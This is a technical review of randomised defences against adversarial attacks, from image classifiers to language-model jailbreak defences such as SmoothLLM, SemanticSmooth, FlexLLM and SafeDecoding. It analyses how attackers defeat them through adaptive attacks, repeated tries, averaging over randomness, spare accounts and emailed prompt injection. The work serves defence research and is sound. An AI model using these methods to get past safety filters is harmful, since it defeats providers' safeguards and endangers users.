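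Larger experiments are consistent with the proof. BaRT, a defence that applies a random series of transformations to each picture, had resisted attack for three years. Gao and colleagues tested versions with up to six transformations. Retraining raised accuracy on ordinary pictures above 90%, but also raised the attacker's success rate to nearly 100%.

They acknowledge that random defences hinder attackers who know little about the defence and can make only a few queries, because noise makes it hard to tell whether a small change to the image has helped. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) still lists random changes to the input among the ways to mislead attackers who see only a classifier's scores, but notes that these changes can worsen predictions on harmless inputs.

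### How far the comparison with language models goes

The main lesson from these defences also applies to language models. Randomness disrupts an attack tuned to one outcome, such as an image optimised for one padding pattern or a prompt optimised for one greedy reply. It is much less effective against an attacker who optimises for the average outcome or tries more often. A low success rate for an attack that ignores the randomness is therefore weak evidence of protection in either field.

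Random image defences disturb the gradient because they act before or during the network's computation, whereas temperature acts only after the model has computed its logits. Sampling doesn't hide the gradient from an attacker who has the weights, because they can calculate the exact probability of a chosen reply, and the gradient of that probability, without sampling. Defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model processes it are more similar to the image defences.

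Sampling adds noise for an attacker who sees only text. Telling a prompt with a 2% chance of success from one with a 4% chance takes roughly a thousand replies to each. But greedy decoding could be worse for this attacker, because the model might refuse both prompts every time, hiding a difference that sampling would reveal.

Text also doesn't allow the small changes that PGD relies on, because words are discrete. Gradients are therefore only a rough guide for attacks such as GCG, and a failed gradient attack is even weaker evidence of robustness for a language model than for an image classifier. The second warning sign is still useful. If handwritten prompts, or prompts developed against another model, succeed more often than the gradient attack, the gradient attack is too weak to count as a test.

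The distortion bound has no natural equivalent either. An image attacker must keep the picture looking the same, but someone writing a jailbreak can replace the entire prompt, so they have far more options to search. This also makes the third warning sign less reliable. An image attacker with no distortion limit can turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, so an attack that still fails must be faulty. No prompt is guaranteed to make a language model comply, so a failed attack might mean that the model is robust.

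Finally, the standard of success is usually much lower for a jailbreak. Athalye and colleagues required some pictures to fool the classifier 10 times out of 10. A prompt that works 10% of the time would almost never pass that test, but it is enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

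## Can randomness ever help a defender?

Most of the attackers described so far could try as often as they liked. Game theory gives a reason to think that randomness could help against an attacker who has only one try.

Suppose a provider has two models, A and B. One jailbreak works only on A, another works only on B, no prompt works on both, and the attacker knows all this. If the provider always uses A, the attacker sends the first jailbreak and succeeds every time. If the provider chooses the model by coin toss for each request, either jailbreak succeeds half the time. Even odds are best for the provider. If it used A 70% of the time, for example, the attacker would send the jailbreak for A and succeed 70% of the time.

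The table compares the coin toss with other policies when the attacker can try again:

| Provider's policy | 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use model A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Toss a coin once and keep the result secret | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Toss a coin for every request | 50% | 75% | 97% |
| Run both models and comply only if both would | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Choosing between the two models at random for each request halves the attacker's chance of success on the first try, but makes little difference by the fifth. Choosing one model at random and keeping the choice secret fails sooner, because the attacker can try each jailbreak once. Running both models and refusing if either refuses stops the attack without randomness, but it takes twice the computation and rejects every harmless request that either model would refuse.

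### Random mixtures in theory and in tests

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) analysed a more general game for classifiers with two labels. The defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to alter its inputs. The game penalises the attacker for altering many inputs, or for altering them a lot, to represent practical limits such as a cap on queries.

They proved that this game has no equilibrium if neither side uses randomness. Whatever classifier and attack the two sides choose, at least one side could do better by switching, so no deterministic classifier is optimal against every attack. They also proved that a defender can improve on any deterministic classifier by picking at random between it and a second classifier chosen to resist the best attack on the first.

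Their illustration starts with a classifier on which 8 attacks succeed. Adversarial training reduces the number to 7. With a random mixture, 2 attacks always succeed and 9 succeed half the time, for an average of 6.5. But the mixture does better only if the attacker tries each attack once. With two tries per attack, the expected number of successes is 2 + 9 × 0.75 = 8.75, which is worse than the original 8, and with many tries it approaches 11.

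Pinot and colleagues also built such a mixture for CIFAR-10 photographs. It used an adversarially trained network 80% of the time and a second network the other 20%. Against an attack that computed the exact average of the error over both networks, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone.

That attack turned out to be too weak, and Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explained why in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. An attacker may be able to fool one network by changing a picture in one direction and the other by changing it in a different direction. The gradient of the average error points between the two, and a picture changed that way may fool neither network. Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it doesn't raise the mixture's average accuracy.

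In their version of the experiment, the mixture's accuracy was 61.1% under the older attack and 40.7% under ARC. The adversarially trained network alone had 45.7% accuracy. The mixture also did worse than the single network in every other network design they tried, and the best policy was always to use the adversarially trained network. EOT, the standard attack on random defences, can therefore overstate robustness if it averages an error score instead of the attacker's success rate.

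Dbouk and Shanbhag also tested a mixture of three networks that others had trained to have different weaknesses. Pictures designed to fool one network fooled the others only about 13% of the time, much as in the two-model game. If no picture could fool more than one network, the mixture's accuracy would have stayed near two thirds, apart from ordinary mistakes. ARC cut it to 14.9%, so pictures that fool several networks must have been common. Likewise, a jailbreak written for one language model may fail on another, even though an attacker who targets both could find a prompt that works on both.

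### When a mixture beats its best member

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) shows exactly when mixing models helps. The risk of a mixture, meaning its expected error rate under the best attack, is the average risk of its members minus a "matching penny gap". For two models used equally often, the gap is half the share of inputs on which an attacker can fool each model separately but not both with the same change. This result generalizes one from Dbouk and Shanbhag's *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023).

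Suppose an attacker can fool each of two models on 50% of inputs, and 20% of all inputs need a different change for each model. The mixture's risk is 50% − 10% = 40%, which is lower than either model's. If the second model were vulnerable on 80% of inputs and the 20% stayed the same, the mixture's risk would be 65% − 10% = 55%, and the provider would do better to always use the first model. Mixing works best with models that are about equally strong and have different weaknesses.

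Even when a mixture beats all its members, some other deterministic classifier may beat the mixture. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for decisions with two outcomes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as the mixture. For each input, a random classifier has some probability of choosing "comply". A deterministic classifier can instead comply whenever that probability is above a fixed threshold. The random classifier's risk is at least the average risk across all thresholds, so at least one threshold gives a deterministic classifier that does at least as well.

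The two-model game shows how this works. Suppose also that exactly one of the two models refuses each of 10% of harmless requests, with half of these refusals coming from each model:

| Rule | Attack succeeds on one try | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Always use model A | 100% | 5% |
| Choose a model at random | 50% | 5% |
| Comply if either model would | 100% | 0% |
| Comply only if both would | 0% | 10% |

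The random choice is exactly halfway between the two rules below it, so a provider can always do at least as well by picking whichever of those two it prefers. The random choice's remaining advantage is that it uses less compute, because it runs only one model per request.

The theorem doesn't hold when there are more than two outcomes. For example, an attacker might be able to alter any two of three photographs, of a cat, a dog and a fox, into the same ambiguous picture, but not make all three look alike. A deterministic classifier has to give each ambiguous picture one label. If it always favours the cat, the attacker can still fool it on the dog and the fox. No deterministic rule protects more than one photograph, so the attacker succeeds on at least 67% of them. A classifier that picks between the two possible labels with equal probability is wrong only 50% of the time.

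In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed several such cases in which randomness significantly lowers the best achievable risk. They also identified three conditions the data must meet for randomness to help. The paper, which Pinot co-wrote, is the strongest recent support for the view that randomness matters. Its relevance to jailbreaks is less clear because it studies multiclass problems, while the decision to comply or refuse has two outcomes.

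### Repeated attempts at a random defence

These theorems concern the average error on a single try. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who needs only one success and can submit the same input many times. The paper calls this attacker's advantage the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. The advantage matters most when queries are cheap, failures carry no risk and a success is valuable.

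As before, a random defence survives k tries with probability (1 − p)^k. With a fixed seed, the answer to the same input never changes, so the defence survives k tries whenever it survives the first. Lucas and colleagues conclude that

(1 − p)^k ≤ r

where r is the probability that the version with a fixed seed answers correctly. They present this as guaranteed for every input, but it holds only on average over seeds. With one particular seed and one particular input, r is either 0 or 1.

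If an adversarial input has a 10% chance of succeeding on each try, a defence that draws fresh randomness each time has a 35% chance of withstanding ten tries. With a fixed seed, the input always fails for 90% of seeds and always succeeds for the other 10%. This raises the average chance of withstanding all ten tries to 90%, but a provider with an unlucky seed has a permanent weakness that anyone who finds it can exploit.

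Like greedy decoding, a fixed seed protects only against an attacker who resends exactly the same input, and a small change to the input can get around it.

### What happens when the noise is fixed

Lucas and colleagues tested whether randomness was responsible for the robustness of three well-known image defences. They built a deterministic version of each by fixing the noise, then ran the same type of attack on both versions, giving the attacker full knowledge of the defence.

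Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote on the label. Its random and deterministic versions were about equally robust once the vote included about 5 copies, far fewer than the usual 100. The benefit seems to come from voting over nearby pictures, which doesn't require new noise every time.

The second defence adds noise to a picture, then nudges it back towards ordinary pictures using an energy-based model, which scores how typical a picture is. Holding the noise constant made almost no difference.

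DiffPure, the third, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model that many image generators use. Here the fixed noise did matter:

| Noise patterns used in turn | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 83% |
| New random noise every time | 88% |

With three patterns, the deterministic version matched the random one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise, since one fixed pattern preserves 76% of it. The other 21 points may be due to an attack that didn't allow for the changing patterns. Two or three patterns in a fixed order are perfectly predictable, so an attacker could calculate the average over all of them.

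Randomized smoothing comes with a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the label, but the guarantee no longer holds if the noise seed is fixed and the attacker knows it. In these experiments, knowing the noise gave the attacker essentially no advantage when the vote used at least 5 copies, though an experimental result is weaker than a proof.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes a general way to turn a randomised classifier into a deterministic one that is just as robust. In a test on a defence called Random Projection Filters, the deterministic version resisted various attacks better than the original.

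Deterministic defences are also easier to test. Lucas and colleagues suggest searching a small subset of the possible changes to a picture by brute force, then checking whether a gradient attack finds the same weaknesses. They tried this on k-winners-take-all, the defence whose output jumps erratically. The brute-force search found 95% of the pictures that any method had shown to be vulnerable, while a single run of the gradient attack found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%. The wider gap on the defended network showed that the defence was making adversarial examples harder for the gradient attack to find. They recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a deterministic version of it.

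### Changing the decoding settings for every request

In computer security, a moving target defence keeps changing a system so that what an attacker learns about it soon goes out of date. Chen, Guo and Yan (2024) applied this idea to decoding settings in *FlexLLM*. Their defence draws a new temperature, top-k value, top-p threshold and limit on reply length for every request. It also varies the system prompt among versions that ChatGPT rephrased.

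The defence first tests 3,990 combinations of settings on harmful requests to decide how often to use each one. As published, the procedure records the settings that lead to a refusal and then makes them less likely to be chosen, which would favour the settings under which the model complies with harmful requests. This may be a mistake in the write-up, since elsewhere the paper treats refusals as failed attacks.

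Chen and colleagues tested five open models of about 7 billion parameters with prompts from four attacks. Without the defence, only Dolphin-llama2-7b had a high average attack success rate, because its developers had removed its refusal training. The defence cut that rate from 33% to 15% on Dolphin, from 9% to 3% on Vicuna-7b, and from 3% to 1% on Llama2-7b-chat. The other two models were at 0% even without the defence.

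Another of their experiments suggests that randomness contributed little to this. It compares the full defence with a single fixed setting and with settings drawn at random. Averaged over the four attacks, the success rates were:

| Model | One fixed setting | Random settings | Full defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin-llama2-7b | 50.5% | 49.0% | 14.5% |
| Vicuna-7b | 11.5% | 13.0% | 2.5% |
| Falcon-7b | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
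| Guanaco-7b | 5.0% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b-chat | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |

Random settings clearly beat the fixed one only for Falcon, and they were slightly worse for three of the models. Most of the improvement must come from the choice of settings or from the new system prompts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. The figures may also be unreliable. The attack success rate on Falcon is 10.5% under a fixed setting here, but 0% without any defence in the main results. Two tables list the same four numbers for the full defence on Dolphin but assign them to different attacks.

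None of the tests included an attacker who averages over the settings. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the target and sends prompts prepared in advance, and they did not measure what happens when that attacker resends a prompt. They did test a "decoding-aware" attacker, who looks for the settings under which each prompt works best. This raised the attacker's success rate against many of the other defences but did not change it against theirs, as one would expect, because the attacker can't choose the settings when the provider draws them at random. A provider who locked the settings would get the same benefit.

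An adaptive attack that tells the model not to apologise succeeded 0% of the time on Llama2-7b-chat using GCG and AutoDAN. But both attacks had already scored 0% on that model with no defence, so the test could not have revealed a weakness.

A stronger attacker could optimise a prompt for its average success over many settings, or resend the same prompt to get a new draw each time. Suppose a prompt always works under 5% of the settings and never under the rest. If a provider picks one setting at random and keeps it, the prompt has a 5% chance of ever working. If the provider picks a new setting for every request, the prompt has a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 tries. A provider who tests the settings first could do better by fixing one that stops the prompt.

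### When an attacker can't afford to fail

Randomness is most useful when a failed attempt costs the attacker something. If a success is worth V to the attacker and a failure costs C, an attempt pays off on average only when

p · V > (1 − p) · C

When an attempt has a 50% chance of success, the attacker is better off not trying only if the loss from a failure exceeds the gain from a success. When the chance is 2%, the loss only has to exceed about a fiftieth of the gain.

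Account bans are one such cost. Suppose that each failed attempt gets the attacker banned with probability d. The chance of succeeding before the ban is then

p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

| Chance of a ban after each failure | p = 50% | p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 67% |
| 10% | 91% | 17% |
| 50% | 67% | 4% |
| 100% | 50% | 2% |

Bans and a low p are much more effective together than separately. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker with p = 2% makes eight or nine attempts on average before succeeding or losing the account, and has a 17% chance of succeeding. Bans are less effective if accounts are easy to replace. Ten accounts would raise this attacker's chance to 84%. A rate limit without bans only slows the attacker down, which helps if the attack has a deadline or if the provider uses the time to notice and fix the weakness.

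Randomness can also make bans more effective. If a model is deterministic, an attacker with an identical copy can perfect a prompt on the copy and then use it once, so the provider sees no failed attempts. In the two-model game, the coin toss makes even a perfectly prepared attacker fail half the time. Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018), in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*, make a similar argument for images. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three random defences they tested, but more randomness forced the attackers to use more computation or make larger changes. The paper suggests that random defences may be adequate where the attacker has to work in real time or can change the input only slightly. The extra computation does not stop an attacker who can prepare in advance.

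Sampling at a positive temperature helps a defender less than the coin toss between two models. In the earlier two-token example, a prompt that makes "comply" the more likely token always works under greedy decoding, and it still works more than half the time at any finite temperature. Sampling therefore reduces the risk from an attacker with one well-prepared prompt by less than half, and the reduction approaches half only at temperatures high enough to damage ordinary replies.

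Prompt injection can come close to a one-shot attack. An attacker who hides an instruction in an email may not know when an AI agent will read it or whether it worked. If the agent reads the email only once, the user's risk is p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so halving p halves the risk. But an attacker who sends the same email to 1,000 people whose agents each have p = 2% can expect about 20 successes. If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can also buy access and test instructions until they find one with a much higher p.

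## Does voting over randomly altered copies of a prompt work?

In the earlier example, choosing between two models by coin toss gives the attacker a 50% chance of succeeding on each try. A defender can make that chance much lower by making many random draws for each request and following the majority, provided that most draws are safe.

Voting over altered copies comes from randomized smoothing, an image defence that adds noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. If two pictures differ by much less than the noise, the two groups of noisy copies look almost the same, so the votes can't differ much either. With normally distributed noise, this guarantees that a label with 84% of the votes keeps its majority under any change to the picture whose total size is below one standard deviation of the noise, however the attacker found that change.

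### From noisy pictures to altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted this to prompts after noticing that the strings GCG adds to a request often stop working when a few of their characters change. Their defence has five steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt.
2. Randomly alter q% of the characters in each copy, by swapping them for random characters, inserting extra ones or overwriting one continuous patch.
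3. Generate a reply to each altered copy.
4. Have a judge label every reply as harmful or safe, and take a majority vote. A tie counts as safe.
5. Return a randomly chosen reply that agrees with the vote.

The defence alters the whole prompt because it cannot identify which part is adversarial. It needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights.

Let α be the probability that the model replies safely to one altered copy of a particular prompt. (It is unrelated to the earlier uses of α.) The N copies are independent draws, so the defence succeeds with probability

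P(safe) = Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), for t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10, the attacker needs at least six harmful replies. The table shows the attacker's chance of success:

| α | One altered copy, no vote | Vote of 10 | Vote of 10, within 100 tries | Vote of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.015% | 1.5% | about 0% |
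| 0.8 | 20% | 0.6% | 47% | about 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 17% | about 100% | 1.7% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 63% | about 100% | 97% |

Voting makes the more likely outcome even more likely, much as a low temperature does with tokens. At α = 0.8, a vote of 10 cuts the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 0.6%. But every new try draws new alterations, so an attacker who resends the prompt 100 times still has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once. A vote of 100 would prevent that, but it would require 100 replies per request. At α = 0.4, voting helps the attacker, and adding more copies helps the attacker further. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for a prompt that still works after more than half of the alterations.

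### The assumption behind the certificate

The formula is only useful to someone who knows α. Robey and colleagues derive it by assuming that the adversarial string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails once at least k of the string's characters have changed and always works otherwise. Then α is the probability that the random alterations hit the string at least k times. For swaps, ignoring the small chance that a character is replaced by itself, this is

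α = Σ C(s, i) · C(m − s, M − i) / C(m, M), for i from k upward

where m is the length of the prompt, s the length of the adversarial string and M the number of altered characters. (The formula printed in *SmoothLLM* has C(M, i) in place of C(s, i), which miscounts the combinations.)

The average prompt that GCG produced against Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the adversarial string. Suppose k = 5. If 5% of the prompt is altered (8 characters), α is just over one half, and the attack wins a vote of 10 copies about a third of the time. If 10% is altered (16 characters), α rises to about 0.99, and the attack almost never wins. In this example, doubling the share of characters altered lowers the attack's success rate far more than adding copies would.

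This certificate is much weaker than the one for images, which covers every change below a certain size. This one covers only attacks that fail when a few characters are changed. It probably doesn't cover a jailbreak written in ordinary language, because a language model, like a human reader, can still understand a story with a few misspelled words.

The assumption is also too strict for GCG itself. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, changed increasing numbers of characters in adversarial strings and measured how often the attacks still worked on two 7-billion-parameter models. Success fell gradually instead of dropping to zero at some k. For GCG against Llama 2 with random swaps, they fitted the curve

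ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

which gives about 30% with no changes, 4% with six and 2% with ten, and never falls below 1.3%. Overwriting a continuous patch was less effective, with almost 10% of attacks surviving ten changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra replace the old assumption with a probabilistic one, under which an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The lower limit on α is then (1 − ε) times the probability of at least k changes. In their worked case, an organisation accepts ε = 5%, takes k = 6 from the curve and wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time. They recommend 10 copies. With their prompt length and 10% alteration, α is about 0.93, and by the formula two copies would be enough, since the attack would succeed only if both replies were harmful.

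That calculation has a gap because the definition applies ε to a single prompt, while the curve is an average over many. An average of 5% could mean that every prompt still works after 5% of alterations, in which case the vote eliminates nearly all the risk. It could also mean that 5% of prompts still work after every alteration, in which case the attacker succeeds on those prompts however many copies vote. Telling these cases apart would require altering each prompt many times and reporting α for each one. The threat model also excludes an attacker who adapts to the defence.

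### SmoothLLM's own results

Robey and colleagues tested ready-made jailbreaks on four models that are now old, using 10 copies and 5% alteration. The table shows attack success rates:

| Attack | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

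The defence cut the success rates of GCG and two other attacks that append strings to the request, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to almost zero. PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, still succeeded at least half as often against Vicuna and GPT-4 as it did without the defence. The paper's headline figures look better partly because they use whichever combination of N and q worked best. For PAIR against GPT-3.5, they show a 29-fold reduction, compared with about sixfold at the fixed setting in the table.

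A variant of the defence helps to explain why PAIR still worked. It treats a prompt as a jailbreak only if all 10 replies to the altered copies are harmful, and is meant to preserve usefulness by answering the original prompt instead of an altered copy. Under the rule as printed, the model would answer the original prompt whenever the replies to the copies were safe, which would let GCG through. Robey and colleagues presumably meant that the model answers the original only if every copy gets an answer, and otherwise refuses.

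On that reading, the attacker has to win all 10 votes instead of six. The chance of success for a prompt with α = 0.4 would fall from 63% to 0.6%. Yet PAIR's success rate against Vicuna fell only from 47% to 43%. Most of the PAIR prompts that beat the majority vote must therefore have survived nearly every alteration, so extra copies could not have stopped them.

Robey and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. GCG needs gradients, and they prove that SmoothLLM has none because it draws random copies and takes a yes-or-no vote, so they conclude that GCG can't attack it directly. Image defences with shattered gradients also resisted direct gradient attacks until attackers substituted a smooth approximation, and Robey and colleagues built a similar approximation of SmoothLLM. Changing characters can change the number of tokens in a prompt, so the gradients from different copies don't line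 up. They therefore altered tokens instead, optimised the adversarial string for its average effect over the altered copies, and then used it against the real defence.

These strings worked no better than ordinary GCG strings. That is weak evidence of robustness, because an attack designed around a defence should normally beat one that isn't. The substitute may have been a poor match for the real defence. The researchers did not run an adaptive version of PAIR, which needs only the defended model's replies and no gradients.

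### Rewriting the prompt instead of misspelling it

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps the vote but changes how the copies are altered. Its defence, SemanticSmooth, asks the model to rewrite each copy in one of seven ways: correcting the spelling, changing the verb tense, using synonyms, translating, summarising, paraphrasing or reformatting. The rewrites differ from copy to copy because the model samples them. A small neural network can also learn which kind of rewrite suits each prompt. It mostly chose summaries and reformatting for jailbreaks, and milder changes such as spelling corrections for harmless requests.

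A summary can remove the fictional setting that made a harmful request look acceptable, but random typos can't. Correcting the spelling of PAIR prompts achieves little because they rarely contain mistakes.

Ji and colleagues tested both defences with attacks prepared on the undefended model and with attacks run directly against the defended one. Robey was one of the lead authors, so this was not an independent test of SmoothLLM. The table shows success rates on 50 harmful requests to Vicuna:

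| Defence | PAIR, prepared in advance | PAIR, run on the defence | AutoDAN, prepared in advance | AutoDAN, run on the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM, insertions | 56% | 62% | 52% | 78% |
| SemanticSmooth, summaries only | 28% | 38% | 28% | 46% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |

SemanticSmooth did clearly better than SmoothLLM against fluent attacks, but both were less effective when the attack could adapt to the defence. The learned version of SemanticSmooth stopped 80% of the PAIR prompts prepared in advance, but when PAIR ran against the defence, its success rate was only 55% lower than on the undefended model. SmoothLLM with insertions blocked almost half of the prepared AutoDAN prompts, but reduced the success rate of adaptive AutoDAN by little more than a tenth.

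### Tests by other researchers

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, retested both defences while promoting a rival that first garbles each copy and then rewrites it. They had an interest in the older defences doing badly, but their results for Vicuna are broadly similar to those of Ji and colleagues. They also measured usefulness with a standard test of whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase letters". The attack here is PAIR, run directly against each defended model:

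| Measure | Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | None | 98% | 12% | 32% | 56% |
| Attack success | SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% |
| Attack success | SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% |
| Instructions followed | None | 38.1% | 36.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Instructions followed | SmoothLLM | 19.8% | 17.0% | 31.3% | 44.0% |
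| Instructions followed | SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 35.4% | 30.9% | 56.2% | 58.7% |

On Qwen2.5, the newest of these models, SmoothLLM halved the model's ability to follow instructions and lowered adaptive PAIR's success rate by only 4 percentage points. It cut GCG's success rate from 95.2% to 8.6% on Vicuna, but only from 19.4% to 12.0% on Qwen2.5. SemanticSmooth roughly halved adaptive PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5 with a small loss of usefulness. It was less effective on that model against AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that combines several jailbreak strategies, lowering its success rate from 60% to 46%.

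Lin and colleagues call their defence "guaranteed", but their theorem has the same limitation as the original certificate. It shows that the vote succeeds if α is high enough, but not whether α will be high enough for the next attack. Adaptive PAIR still succeeded 22% of the time against their defence on Vicuna.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) report the least favourable results in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources such as Reddit and GitHub, and sent them to six newer open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The prompts were not tailored to any defence, so this was an easier test for the defences than an adaptive attack. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing.

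Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so smoothing could not have improved them. The informative results are for the other two:

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 62.5% |

Pratap and colleagues suggest that random typos disturb the wording that Phi-4 learned to refuse while leaving the meaning intact. Voting could then make things worse by turning prompts that usually work into prompts that almost always work. But the increase for Phi-4 may be partly luck. Its p-value is about 0.03, and it was the largest increase among 30 combinations of model and defence, of which one or two would normally pass the 5% threshold by chance. The evidence is firmer that voting has no consistent benefit. Semantic smoothing did much better in the tests by Ji and colleagues, perhaps because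 they used different models and attacks and had trained the network that chose the rewrites on other PAIR prompts.

### What the extra copies cost

SmoothLLM makes the model write N replies to every request, including harmless ones, and the user has to wait for the vote before seeing any of them. Lin and colleagues timed their related defence at 0.7 seconds with one copy, 1.6 with two and 7.7 with ten. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker bears the heavier burden, because GCG uses about 256,000 queries to produce one adversarial string. That comparison favours the defence too much, because the provider has to generate the extra replies for every request, while other people can reuse a string once an attacker has found it. PAIR also needs far fewer queries than GCG.

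The judge adds another difficulty. Checking replies against a list of refusal phrases takes little computation but is unreliable. When Robey and colleagues altered 20% of the characters, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the question made no sense, which counted as a jailbreak because the reply contained no refusal phrase. A second language model can judge replies more carefully, but *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) points out that an auxiliary model adds computation and may itself need defending.

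Much of the loss in usefulness comes from returning a reply to a damaged prompt. A provider can avoid this by using the altered copies only to decide whether to answer, then answering the original. The variant with the unanimous vote did this, and Robey and colleagues report that it followed instructions as well as the undefended model. But requiring unanimity can block harmless requests. If a model mistakenly refuses 5% of the altered copies of a harmless request, it has a 40% chance of refusing at least one of 10 copies.

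### The alteration, the vote and the randomness

Most of the protection comes from altering the prompt rather than from voting. On Kumarappan and Mehrotra's curve, changing ten characters of a GCG string once, with no vote, cuts the attack's success rate from about 30% to 2%. Lin and colleagues found that attack success depended less on the number of copies than on how much of the prompt they altered. Their defence held GCG's success rate below 1% with ten copies and at or below 1% with two.

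Ji and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison, because they also tested a defence that paraphrases the prompt once and doesn't vote. On Vicuna, prepared PAIR prompts succeeded 36% of the time against the single paraphrase and 40% against a vote over several paraphrases. AutoDAN prompts succeeded 50% and 52% of the time. With 50 requests, these gaps amount to one or two prompts. Voting did seem to help against GCG, whose success rate fell from 20% to 12%. The comparison isn't perfect, since a different model wrote the single paraphrases. The type of rewrite clearly mattered more than voting. When both defences used voting, PAIR succeeded 50% of the time against rewrites that changed only the verb tense and 28% against summaries.

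Voting helps mainly against attacks that most alterations already stop, making a fairly reliable defence very reliable. It doesn't stop fluent prompts that survive nearly every alteration, because most of the altered copies still work.

None of these experiments shows a benefit from drawing new alterations for every request. For images, Lucas and colleagues found that smoothing with fixed noise was about as robust as smoothing with new noise. A text defence could likewise compute its random seed from the prompt and a secret key. A repeated prompt would then always get the same 10 alterations and, if the model also decoded deterministically, the same vote. At α = 0.8, an attacker who sent the same prompt 100 times would have a 0.6% chance of success instead of 47%. As with any fixed seed, though, an attacker who slightly changed the prompt on each try would still have about a 47% chance.

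## Do decoders that steer away from harmful text hold up?

SmoothLLM alters the prompt and takes a majority vote among the replies, while other defences keep the prompt unchanged and modify how the model generates its reply. Temperature, top-k and top-p use only a token's probability or rank, so they don't distinguish a refusal from a harmful instruction. Safety-aware decoders add information about which continuation is safe, which may come from a second model, a list of refusal words, a monitor or a scorer. An attacker then has to get past that source as well as the model.

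### SafeDecoding

When a GCG prompt jailbreaks the open model Vicuna, "Sure" is by far the most likely first token, but words that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", still rank near the top. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to make those words more likely.

They first make an "expert", a copy of the model that refuses more readily. To train it, they collected the model's own replies to 36 harmful requests, kept the ones that GPT-4 recognised as refusals, and fine-tuned the copy on them, which takes less than a minute. Using the model's own refusals keeps the wording of the two versions similar. When a user sends a request, the decoder works as follows:

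1. The original model and the expert each rank the possible next tokens.
2. The decoder takes the top k tokens from each ranking and keeps those on both lists, raising k until the lists share at least five.
3. It gives each shared token x a new score, P(x) = p(x) + w · (e(x) − p(x)), where p is the original model's probability, e is the expert's and w is a weight, set to 3. It then rescales the scores to sum to one.
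4. After two tokens, the original model writes the rest alone.

Suppose a jailbreak makes the original model choose "Sure" with 90% probability and "Sorry" with 5%, while the expert gives them 10% and 80%. The score for "Sure" is 0.90 + 3 × (0.10 − 0.90) = −1.50, and the score for "Sorry" is 0.05 + 3 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 2.30, so the reply begins with a refusal. A negative score can't be a probability, but the experiments used greedy decoding, which just picks the token with the highest score.

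Because w is greater than 1, the formula moves the probabilities past the expert's. With only two options, "comply" and "refuse", the decoder complies when 3e − 2p is above 0.5, where p and e are now the original model's and the expert's probabilities of complying. If the original model is certain to comply, the decoder complies only when the expert's probability of complying is above 83%. This makes jailbreaks harder, but the decoder can also refuse a harmless request that both models are more likely to answer than refuse.

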